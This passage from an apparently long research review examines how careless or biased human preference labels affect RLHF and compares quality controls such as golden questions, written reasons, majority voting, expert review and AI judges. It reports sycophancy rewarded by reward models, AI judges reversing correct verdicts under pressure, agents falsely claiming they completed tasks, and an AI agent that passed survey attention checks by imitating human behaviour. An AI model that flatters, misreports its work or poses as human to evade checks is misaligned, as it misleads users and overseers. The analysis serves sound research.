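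Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When a reward model picked the best of several responses, increasing the number of candidates made flattery more common on those prompts and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts.

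Attentive annotators may prefer agreement too, so none of this shows that careless ones caused the gaps. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also labels the responses, as in Anthropic's early project. They haven't tested this, but a developer could by having different people write the prompts and label the responses. Their theory assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, which real training only approximates.

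One proposal is to subtract a fixed penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief, just large enough to keep training from making flattery more common. Like the correction for flipped labels, this requires the developer to know what is wrong. It also needs software that recognises agreement reliably, and the model may learn to flatter in ways the software doesn't detect.

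### Strain shared by many annotators

Working conditions that many annotators share can also bias their labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained distress may change what annotators reward. An annotator who has spent weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might come to prefer responses that comfort the user immediately and delay practical advice. She may have read this material while labelling preferences or while moderating content for the same vendor.

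In the worked example, a fifth of the labels come from people under strain, who choose the comforting response 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. This raises the comforting response's share of the labels from 50 to 53 percent and gives it a score advantage of 0.12. By the formula for the trained model, at β = 10 that advantage would multiply the odds of the comforting response over the other one by 3.3, compared with training on labels without the strain.

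Adding annotators who work under the same conditions would not remove the shift. Shared conditions can also make the shift harder to measure, because the annotators' judgments are not independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as 48 independent annotators.

The usual checks might miss the effect of strain on labels. Annotators under the same strain would agree with one another, and each would probably give the same answer twice if the repeated items came close together. Paying for effort wouldn't help either, because these annotators may already be reading every word. An expert working under better conditions might notice the difference, but it would look like a difference in taste.

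The hypothesis is untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call it plausible but unproven, and the numbers in their example are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and no study they cite measures whether strain changed anyone's preference labels.

One of their five predictions is that models affected by such labels will be unusually comforting on prompts about distress and loneliness but not on neutral ones. Anyone can test this on a public model, but a positive result would be weak evidence. Rested annotators would probably also want more comfort in a reply about bereavement than in one about tax, and a developer may have deliberately trained the model to respond this way.

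A more direct prediction is that an annotator's preference for comforting responses should grow with her exposure to distressing material. Testing this requires vendors' and developers' records of who labelled what and when. Even with those records, differences in preference could reflect the task rather than the exposure, because annotators who see more distressing material may be doing different tasks from the rest. A vendor could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning distressing and neutral work for a few weeks, then giving everyone the same pairs to compare.

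## Tests of quality control methods

A developer can correct for careless labels during training only if it knows what kind of errors they contain, so projects also try to keep such labels out of the data. They hide test items among the real ones, ask annotators to explain their choices, buy several labels for each pair, or give part of the work to AI models. Projects that describe their methods usually combine several and publish no comparison with labels collected without these methods, so it is hard to tell what any one method achieves.

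### Letting a reward model choose the golden questions

A golden question needs an answer that every attentive annotator would give; otherwise, a careful annotator may fail it. It also has to look like the ordinary items, or a careless annotator may recognise it and concentrate only on the test. Liu and colleagues derive both requirements from their contract model and recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions.

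Writing that many by hand takes time, so they have a reward model pick them from the pairs that are waiting for labels. The model's two scores give the probability p̂ that people prefer the first response, by the Bradley-Terry formula. The certainty of the pair is then

$$2\left|\hat{p} - \frac{1}{2}\right|$$

If the scores are equal, the certainty is zero. If they differ by 2, p̂ is 0.88 and the certainty is 0.76. The developer selects the pairs with the highest certainty and treats the higher-scoring response in each as the right answer.

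Liu and colleagues compared a reward model's answers with the recorded labels in six datasets. In most datasets, the model agreed with more than 90 percent of the labels on the tenth of pairs where it was most certain. Two other reward models gave similar results. The labels in one dataset, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4, so the test on that dataset only compares two AI models.

An answer key that careful people match only 90 percent of the time is a poor basis for judging annotators. On average, a careful annotator would fail three golden questions out of 30, and one who flips a coin on every fifth pair would fail five or six. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts remove doubtful items from the reward model's list. A developer can also set a much stricter threshold for certainty, as Liu and colleagues did in their experiment.

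### Golden questions against instructed checks

In that experiment, 90 people recruited on Prolific were each asked to pick the safer response in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Seven pairs were ordinary items and two were tests. For half the participants, the tests were two golden questions on which the reward model gave the preferred response a probability above 0.9999, which requires a score gap of more than 9.

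The other half got instructed checks. The researchers made these from the same two pairs by adding a sentence to the prompt that identified it as an attention check and specified which response would earn the bonus. They told everyone in the task description that they would receive a bonus, worth half the base payment, only if they answered the attention check correctly.

The table shows how often participants chose the dataset's preferred response on the seven ordinary pairs.

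| Type of test | Participants who passed both tests | Participants who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that golden questions are better at telling good annotators from bad ones. The result supports this, but the sample is too small to establish it. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, or about 0.3 of a question per person. The standard error of that difference would be roughly five points even if half of each group had failed, which would make the comparison about as precise as it could be.

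They also suggest that golden questions influence annotators' behaviour more strongly, which the experiment can't show. A careful person will usually pass the tests and do well on the other pairs even if the tests have no effect on her. To learn whether testing makes people more careful, the researchers would have to compare whole groups, including one that had no tests. The four averages in the table don't show which group was more accurate overall, because that also depends on how many people passed.

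Some evidence that golden questions raise effort comes from tasks other than preference labelling. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) cites earlier research in which golden questions improved crowd workers' performance. Liu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Christopher Harris, in which rewards based on golden questions made workers more accurate at human-resources tasks. In the Prolific experiment, the seven ordinary pairs were fairly clear, because the researchers had kept only pairs on which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 0.9. The experiment therefore can't show whether golden questions identify people who work carefully on close pairs.

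### Passing a test without reading much

The instructed checks in this experiment tested whether people read the prompt. The instruction was an extra sentence at the end of the prompt, so an annotator could pass without looking at either response. A careful reader could also fail, because one of the published checks told participants to select a response with advice on humiliating a former partner online, although the task was to choose the safer response. This may be why people who failed the instructed checks still got 83 percent of the ordinary pairs right.

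Without the extra sentence, the same pair is a golden question, which also requires little reading. One response opens by calling the plan a nasty strategy to avoid, and the other immediately explains how to carry it out, so an annotator who reads ten words of each will choose correctly. Pairs like this are probably common at the top of the list, because a reward model's confidence should be highest when one response is bad from its first line.

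Golden questions chosen for certainty should therefore catch annotators who click without reading, but most skimmers will probably pass. In the tenancy example, the better answer mentioned written notice only in passing. A pair like that would test careful reading, but a reward model might give the two answers similar scores, in which case the pair would never reach the list. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much of each pair their participants read. Researchers could measure this by adding golden questions to an experiment with blurred text, like the one by de Langis and colleagues.

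A developer can also choose golden questions on which a known shortcut fails. Suppose an annotator always picks the longer response and has to answer at least eight of ten golden questions correctly to pass. If the longer response has a 70 percent chance of being right on each question, she will pass 38 percent of the time. At 50 percent, she will pass about 5 percent of the time. A reward model that favours length will tend to be most certain when the longer response is also the better one, so the developer has to balance the lengths deliberately.

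### Leaked test items and AI answers

A project that reuses its golden questions risks exposing them. Suppose it has 100 golden questions and gives each annotator a random 30 of them a week, but sends each ordinary pair to only one annotator. If two annotators compare what they have seen, they will find about nine items in common, all of them golden questions. If ten annotators pool their lists, each can identify about 96 percent of her own golden questions.

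In 2018 Alessandro Checco, Jo Bates and Gianluca Demartini showed that workers could automate the detection of golden questions. They built a browser plug-in that sent information about each worker's items to a shared server, which flagged the likely ones. In their experiment, workers who used the plug-in spent more time on the flagged questions but did not entirely neglect the rest, and the overall quality of their work rose. This outcome is milder than the theory predicts, but workers who joined such a scheme to save effort might behave differently from study participants.

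One person with many accounts can pool the test items seen across them without help. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a method that groups accounts with similar answers, then uses golden questions to identify the groups that one person controls. It adds that such a person may recognise the golden questions and answer them well enough to escape detection. Vendors whose workers rent accounts face a similar problem.

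Selecting golden questions by certainty helps against leaks, because a developer can draw new ones from each batch instead of reusing a fixed set. Giving ordinary pairs to several annotators also helps, because repetition then no longer reveals which items are tests.

Fresh items don't help against annotators who copy a chatbot's answers. The developer picked those questions because an AI model found them easy, so another AI model will probably answer them correctly. Instructed checks don't help either. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI agent posing as a person in online surveys passed 99.8 percent of attention checks. It also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors, some of the signs vendors look for in activity logs. An annotator with such a tool could break a project's ban on AI and still pass every check.

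### Checks on a large project

Researchers at Meta used attention tests while collecting Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026). They recruited the annotators through a vendor, which paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. The annotators first went through a training phase, in which 9.4 percent of the tasks were attention tests. They then chose between four responses at a time and explained their choice in writing for 44 percent of the comparisons in the dataset.

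Reviewers audited these explanations. The project removed more than 350 annotators, some because they were suspected of using AI to write their explanations. The number removed equals about a tenth of the number whose work is in the dataset.

Annotators have a strong reason to be careful during training, when the project is deciding whether to keep them. Once the tests stop, they have less to lose by skimming. The median annotator made only 67 comparisons, so most had little time to get bored, but some made many times more. Annotators were also paid by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by hurrying.

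Annotators were instructed to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company or anyone else might value. A reviewer therefore couldn't call a choice wrong just because an expert would have chosen differently. Auditing the written reasons was a way to look for signs of effort without penalising unusual tastes.

No published comparison shows that these checks improved the labels. The paper's training experiments test a method for generating more varied responses to choose from. GPT-4o picked the preferred responses, so the quality of the human labels had no effect on the results.

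The project's own records could provide a better test. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. If the removed annotators labelled some of these, the researchers could check whether their choices were more random than other people's on pairs where nearly everyone else agreed. They could also train one reward model with the removed annotators' labels and one without. They would need to drop an equal number of randomly chosen labels from the dataset that includes those annotators, so that any difference between the models came from label quality and not dataset size.

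### Written reasons

Written reasons can expose an annotator who writes "good response" every time. But Wu's swapping experiment showed that a convincing reason does not prove the annotator read both responses before choosing. A reviewer also has to read the responses to tell whether the reason fits them, which takes about as long as an expert check.

An annotator can use a chatbot to produce a false explanation with little effort. She can click at random, paste in the response she happened to choose, and ask for two sentences in its favour. The explanation will then mention real details from the response.

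Written explanations are expensive even before anyone reviews them. If each of the roughly 103,000 explanations in Community Alignment took one minute to write, the total would be 1,700 hours, which would cost between $48,000 and $154,000 at the project's hourly rates. But researchers can use the explanations to train models as well as for quality control.

Asking people to explain a choice may also change it. In a 1991 experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students rated several strawberry jams. Those who had to analyse their reasons agreed less with expert tasters than those who only gave ratings. In preference labelling, an annotator might favour whichever response is easier to defend in a sentence, such as the one with more facts. A developer could test this by asking a random half of its annotators for reasons and comparing the two groups' choices.

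### Several labels for each pair

A developer who buys several labels for the same pair can outvote a careless one. Suppose annotators flip a coin on every fifth pair and otherwise always recognise the better response. Each annotator is then right 90 percent of the time, and a majority of three is right 97 percent of the time. The gain is much smaller when careful annotators would split 60 to 40 on a pair. With the same rate of coin flipping, a single annotator picks the more popular response 58 percent of the time, and a majority of three picks it 62 percent of the time.

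Published costs for this method come from other kinds of labelling. *QA-Align* (2021) paid workers to match questions and answers that express the same information in two different sentences. One worker's labels for an item cost 30 cents. For the items used in testing, two workers labelled each item independently and a third resolved their disagreements, which cost 82 cents per item in all.

At those prices, $8,200 buys 10,000 labels with arbitration or about 27,300 without it. If annotators label one item in five at random, the earlier formula for random errors makes the 27,300 single labels worth about 17,500 clean ones for training. Arbitration would then be a poor use of the money even if it removed every error. By the same formula, it becomes the better choice only when annotators label less than about 60 percent of the items with care. The calculation is rough and covers only random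 labelling, but it suggests that a developer should collect second and third labels for test data, as *QA-Align* did, because every wrong label there distorts the measurements.

Extra labels also let the developer check the annotators without an expert. Someone who often disagrees with two colleagues on easy pairs is probably careless. But if most annotators take the same shortcut, a careful annotator will disagree with them and look careless.

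Collusion has the same effect. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) notes that majority voting is vulnerable to workers who coordinate their answers. A person who controls two of the three accounts assigned to a pair decides the result, and the disagreement counts against the honest third annotator. A vendor can make this harder by assigning pairs at random across a large workforce.

### Discarding disputed pairs

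Some projects keep only the pairs on which annotators agree. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students in computer science labelled each item according to a stated criterion. The researchers discarded 23 percent of the items because the criterion was invalid, and then 15 percent because the students' preferences conflicted. This left 3,725 pairs, so they probably started with around 5,700.

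Requiring unanimity is strict if annotators are careless. Suppose again that each annotator flips a coin on every fifth pair. Three annotators will then disagree on 27 percent of the pairs with an obvious answer, and the project will discard those pairs. They will also agree by chance on a quarter of the pairs that divide careful people evenly, and those pairs will stay in the dataset with unanimous labels that reflect no real preference.

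The rule also removes many of the pairs on which human judgement is most useful. This is reasonable for a test of reward models, because a disputed pair has no clear answer to score them against. But a training set needs some close pairs, and a model trained only on pairs that labellers agreed on may become too confident about questions that divide people.

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept disputed items and used them to make a harder test. Their 1,019 items are records of AI agents using a computer, some of them 100 steps long, and the label marks whether the agent completed its task. Three people judged each record independently. When they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined it together and decided.

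### What expert review costs

The human work on *OSReward* took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per item, including a second check of the hardest items. At the hourly rates paid for Community Alignment, each item would cost between $22 and $71. A preference label is usually much quicker to check than a long computer session, but a legal or medical comparison could take a similar amount of time if the reviewer looks up the facts.

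Having two reviewers discuss disputed items together has an advantage when nobody can observe their effort, because each has to justify her verdict to the other. But their opinions are then not independent, and the junior or less stubborn reviewer may give way. Sending only disputed items to experts saves money but misses any error that all three annotators made. An overconfident answer that misleads one hurried annotator may well mislead the other two.

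The amount of expert checking grows with the workforce. If experts have to check 30 labels a week from each of 200 annotators, they have 6,000 labels to review every week. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* proposes a hierarchy to limit this burden. The supervisor checks a few workers, who check others, and so on. If each person checked ten others, the third layer would contain 1,000 workers, but the supervisor would check only ten people.

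The scheme needs no separate class of reviewers, and the supervisor's work stays limited as the workforce grows. But it relies on people in one layer recognising good work in the next. They can't do this reliably on close pairs, and the supervisor's own tastes would influence everyone's scores. A hierarchy is better suited to labels with a correct answer, such as whether a response obeys a word limit.

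### AI models as judges

Replacing annotators with an AI judge avoids the incentive problem, because the judge doesn't get bored and has no pay at stake. But it applies the same preferences to every pair. If it favours long answers, collecting more labels from it will only repeat that bias, whereas a group of annotators may have different biases.

Wu tested whether AI judges would accept a false account of their own choices. Fifteen models from eight providers each compared 200 pairs of responses and gave reasons for their choices. In the same conversation, Wu then calmly thanked the model for preferring the response it had rejected and asked it to explain that preference. Nine models accepted the false account in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 percent.

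The models did much worse in another version, where Wu described the model's choice correctly but pressed it to change its mind. Among the 13 models for which this comparison was valid, the median model gave in 91.4 percent of the time. A model can therefore recall its choice accurately and still abandon it when someone objects.

Wu also tried leaving the reasons out of the first answer, so that the conversation recorded only the choice. Four models then accepted the false account significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rising from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. These models had apparently been comparing the false account with their own earlier explanation. Six other AI judges still detected nearly all the false accounts.

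These results matter more for a developer that asks an AI judge to reconsider than for ordinary labelling, where the model sees the pair once and gives its choice unchallenged. They don't show that the judge's first answer is wrong. A follow-up such as "are you sure?" could push the model into reversing a correct label, so a repeat check should start a new conversation. None of the 15 models is among the leading ones of late 2026, and newer models may resist pressure better.

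Sun and colleagues tested the accuracy of 27 AI judges by comparing their verdicts with the human verdicts in *OSReward*. The judges often accepted an agent's false claim to have completed a task, and they relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. Hosking and colleagues found a similar weakness in hurried crowd workers, who missed more factual errors in assertive answers.

On the 284 hardest records, the best AI judge was right less than 70 percent of the time, and the average judge was right 52 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that humans judge better, because most of the records were ones on which the human annotators had disagreed. When three annotators split two to one over whether a task succeeded, at most two of them can be right, so the annotators averaged at most 67 percent on such records. That comparison is unfair to the humans, though, since their own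 mistakes helped to select the records.

Cost also limits the use of AI judges. Sun and colleagues say the most reliable ones are too expensive for the millions of judgements that training requires. They trained smaller models on about 100,000 AI-labelled examples and report that these were nearly as accurate as the expensive judges, at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost. Cost should be a smaller obstacle for short text comparisons, because an AI judge has much less to read.

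### Using human labels to guide AI labels

A developer can also use a small set of carefully checked human labels to guide a much larger set of AI labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and ended with 26 million for training.

In the first stage, human annotators verified a set of labels under a strict protocol. They had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI model run any code. They could ask chatbots for help but had to make the decision themselves. The researchers then trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it against the human labels.

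Wherever the reward model made a mistake, the researchers looked for up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. If it was right but not certain, they took fewer. For example, they took four new pairs for a correct choice with a probability of 0.6, and one for a correct choice with a probability of 0.95. Several AI models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The researchers repeated this process eight times and collected about a million pairs.

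The second stage used no further human labels. The researchers used two reward models, one trained only on the human-verified labels, to screen tens of millions of pairs. They kept many pairs for which a reward model's confident prediction matched the existing label, and had AI models relabel others.

The best Qwen3-based reward model from Liu, Zeng and colleagues, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on seven tests, while the best earlier open model in their comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The whole recipe changed at once, so this difference doesn't measure the effect of the quality control alone. But they also tested removing parts of the recipe, and report that the human labels, the AI labels guided by them, and the annotation protocol all contributed.

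This is some of the best evidence that careful human labels are worth paying for, although it comes from the developers of the models. The method also makes hidden effort by the few remaining annotators more important. Each human label can serve as an example for many AI labels, so the errors in a careless one may be repeated. Annotators may also consult chatbots, and nobody can easily tell whether an annotator weighed the chatbot's advice or just copied it.

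Screening by agreement with a reward model also lets through any bias that the human annotators and the public datasets share, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Inferring care from users' choices

OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two responses to their question and asks which is better. The users know what they wanted to find out, while a paid annotator can only guess. But users have no contract or bonus to lose, and OpenAI can't insert golden questions into a private conversation or ask someone to judge the same pair twice.

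*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's response more often than a careless one. The paper uses the earlier formula for a partly careful annotator, with η as the user's attentiveness and p replaced by μ, the share of attentive choices that go to the stronger model. At μ = 0.7, a user who reads half the pairs and chooses at random on the rest picks the stronger model 60 percent of the time. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then estimates each user's attentiveness from her own choices. The developer trains only on labels from users whose estimated attentiveness is above a threshold.

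Cai and Li report numerical experiments in which this filtering improved the trained models. They acknowledge that the choices alone can't separate η from μ. If users choose the stronger model 60 percent of the time, they may all be attentive and μ may be 0.6, or the stronger model may always be better and users may be attentive only a fifth of the time. Cai and Li therefore assume that the developer knows μ, which it can estimate by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of pairs.

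A few dozen pairs give only a rough estimate of μ. With 50 pairs and a true μ of 0.7, the estimate could easily be 0.6 or 0.8. A user who chooses the stronger model 60 percent of the time would appear fully attentive under the first estimate but only one third attentive under the second.

The method also needs many choices from each user. At μ = 0.7, with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction, it needs about 63 comparisons to distinguish a user who is always attentive from one who always clicks at random. Distinguishing an always-attentive user from one who is attentive four times in five takes about 1,470. Few users would put up with that many interruptions, so the method can identify the most careless users but not the slightly careless ones.

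Cai and Li's main analysis also assumes that μ is the same for everyone. A user who asks only simple questions may get equally good responses from both models, and her choices will look random however carefully she reads. They suggest grouping users or taking their questions into account. Shortcuts are harder to deal with. If the stronger model writes the longer response 80 percent of the time, a user who always picks the longer response will choose the stronger model more often than any attentive user does, and the filter will keep all her labels.

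A developer could test the method by giving paid annotators pairs of responses, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and estimating their attentiveness from their choices. The developer could then compare these estimates with the annotators' results on golden questions. The comparison would also show how often attentive annotators look careless because they have unusual but sincere tastes.

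### The methods compared

The ratings in the last column refer to evidence that a method improves or correctly sorts preference labels, not to how widely developers use it.

| Method | What it can detect or correct | What escapes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | Clicking without reading | Skimming, leaked items, copied AI answers | Weak: one experiment with 90 people, on clear pairs |
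| Instructed checks | Not reading the prompt | Not reading the responses, AI agents | Weak: same experiment, with a smaller gap |
| Repeat checks | Coin flips | Any consistent shortcut | Theory and simulation |
| Written reasons | Empty or repetitive explanations | Reasons invented afterwards or written by AI | Weak: large-scale use, but no comparison of label quality |
| Several labels per pair | Isolated careless labels | Shared shortcuts, collusion | Moderate for random errors, mostly from arithmetic and other tasks |
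| Discarding disputed pairs | Some close pairs and isolated errors | Shared errors, agreement by chance | Mixed: depends on where the errors are |
| Expert review | Clear mistakes, including many caused by shortcuts | Errors that the expert shares, carelessness on close pairs | Moderate for clear answers, weak for differences of taste |
| AI judges | Replace tired or hurried annotators | The judge's own biases, reversals under pressure | Moderate, but varies greatly by model and task |
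| Human labels guiding AI labels | Pairs that conflict with verified examples | Biases shared by people and models | Moderate: component tests by the method's developers |
| Inference from users' choices | Users who mostly click at random | Slight carelessness, shortcuts that favour the stronger model | Weak: numerical experiments by the method's authors |
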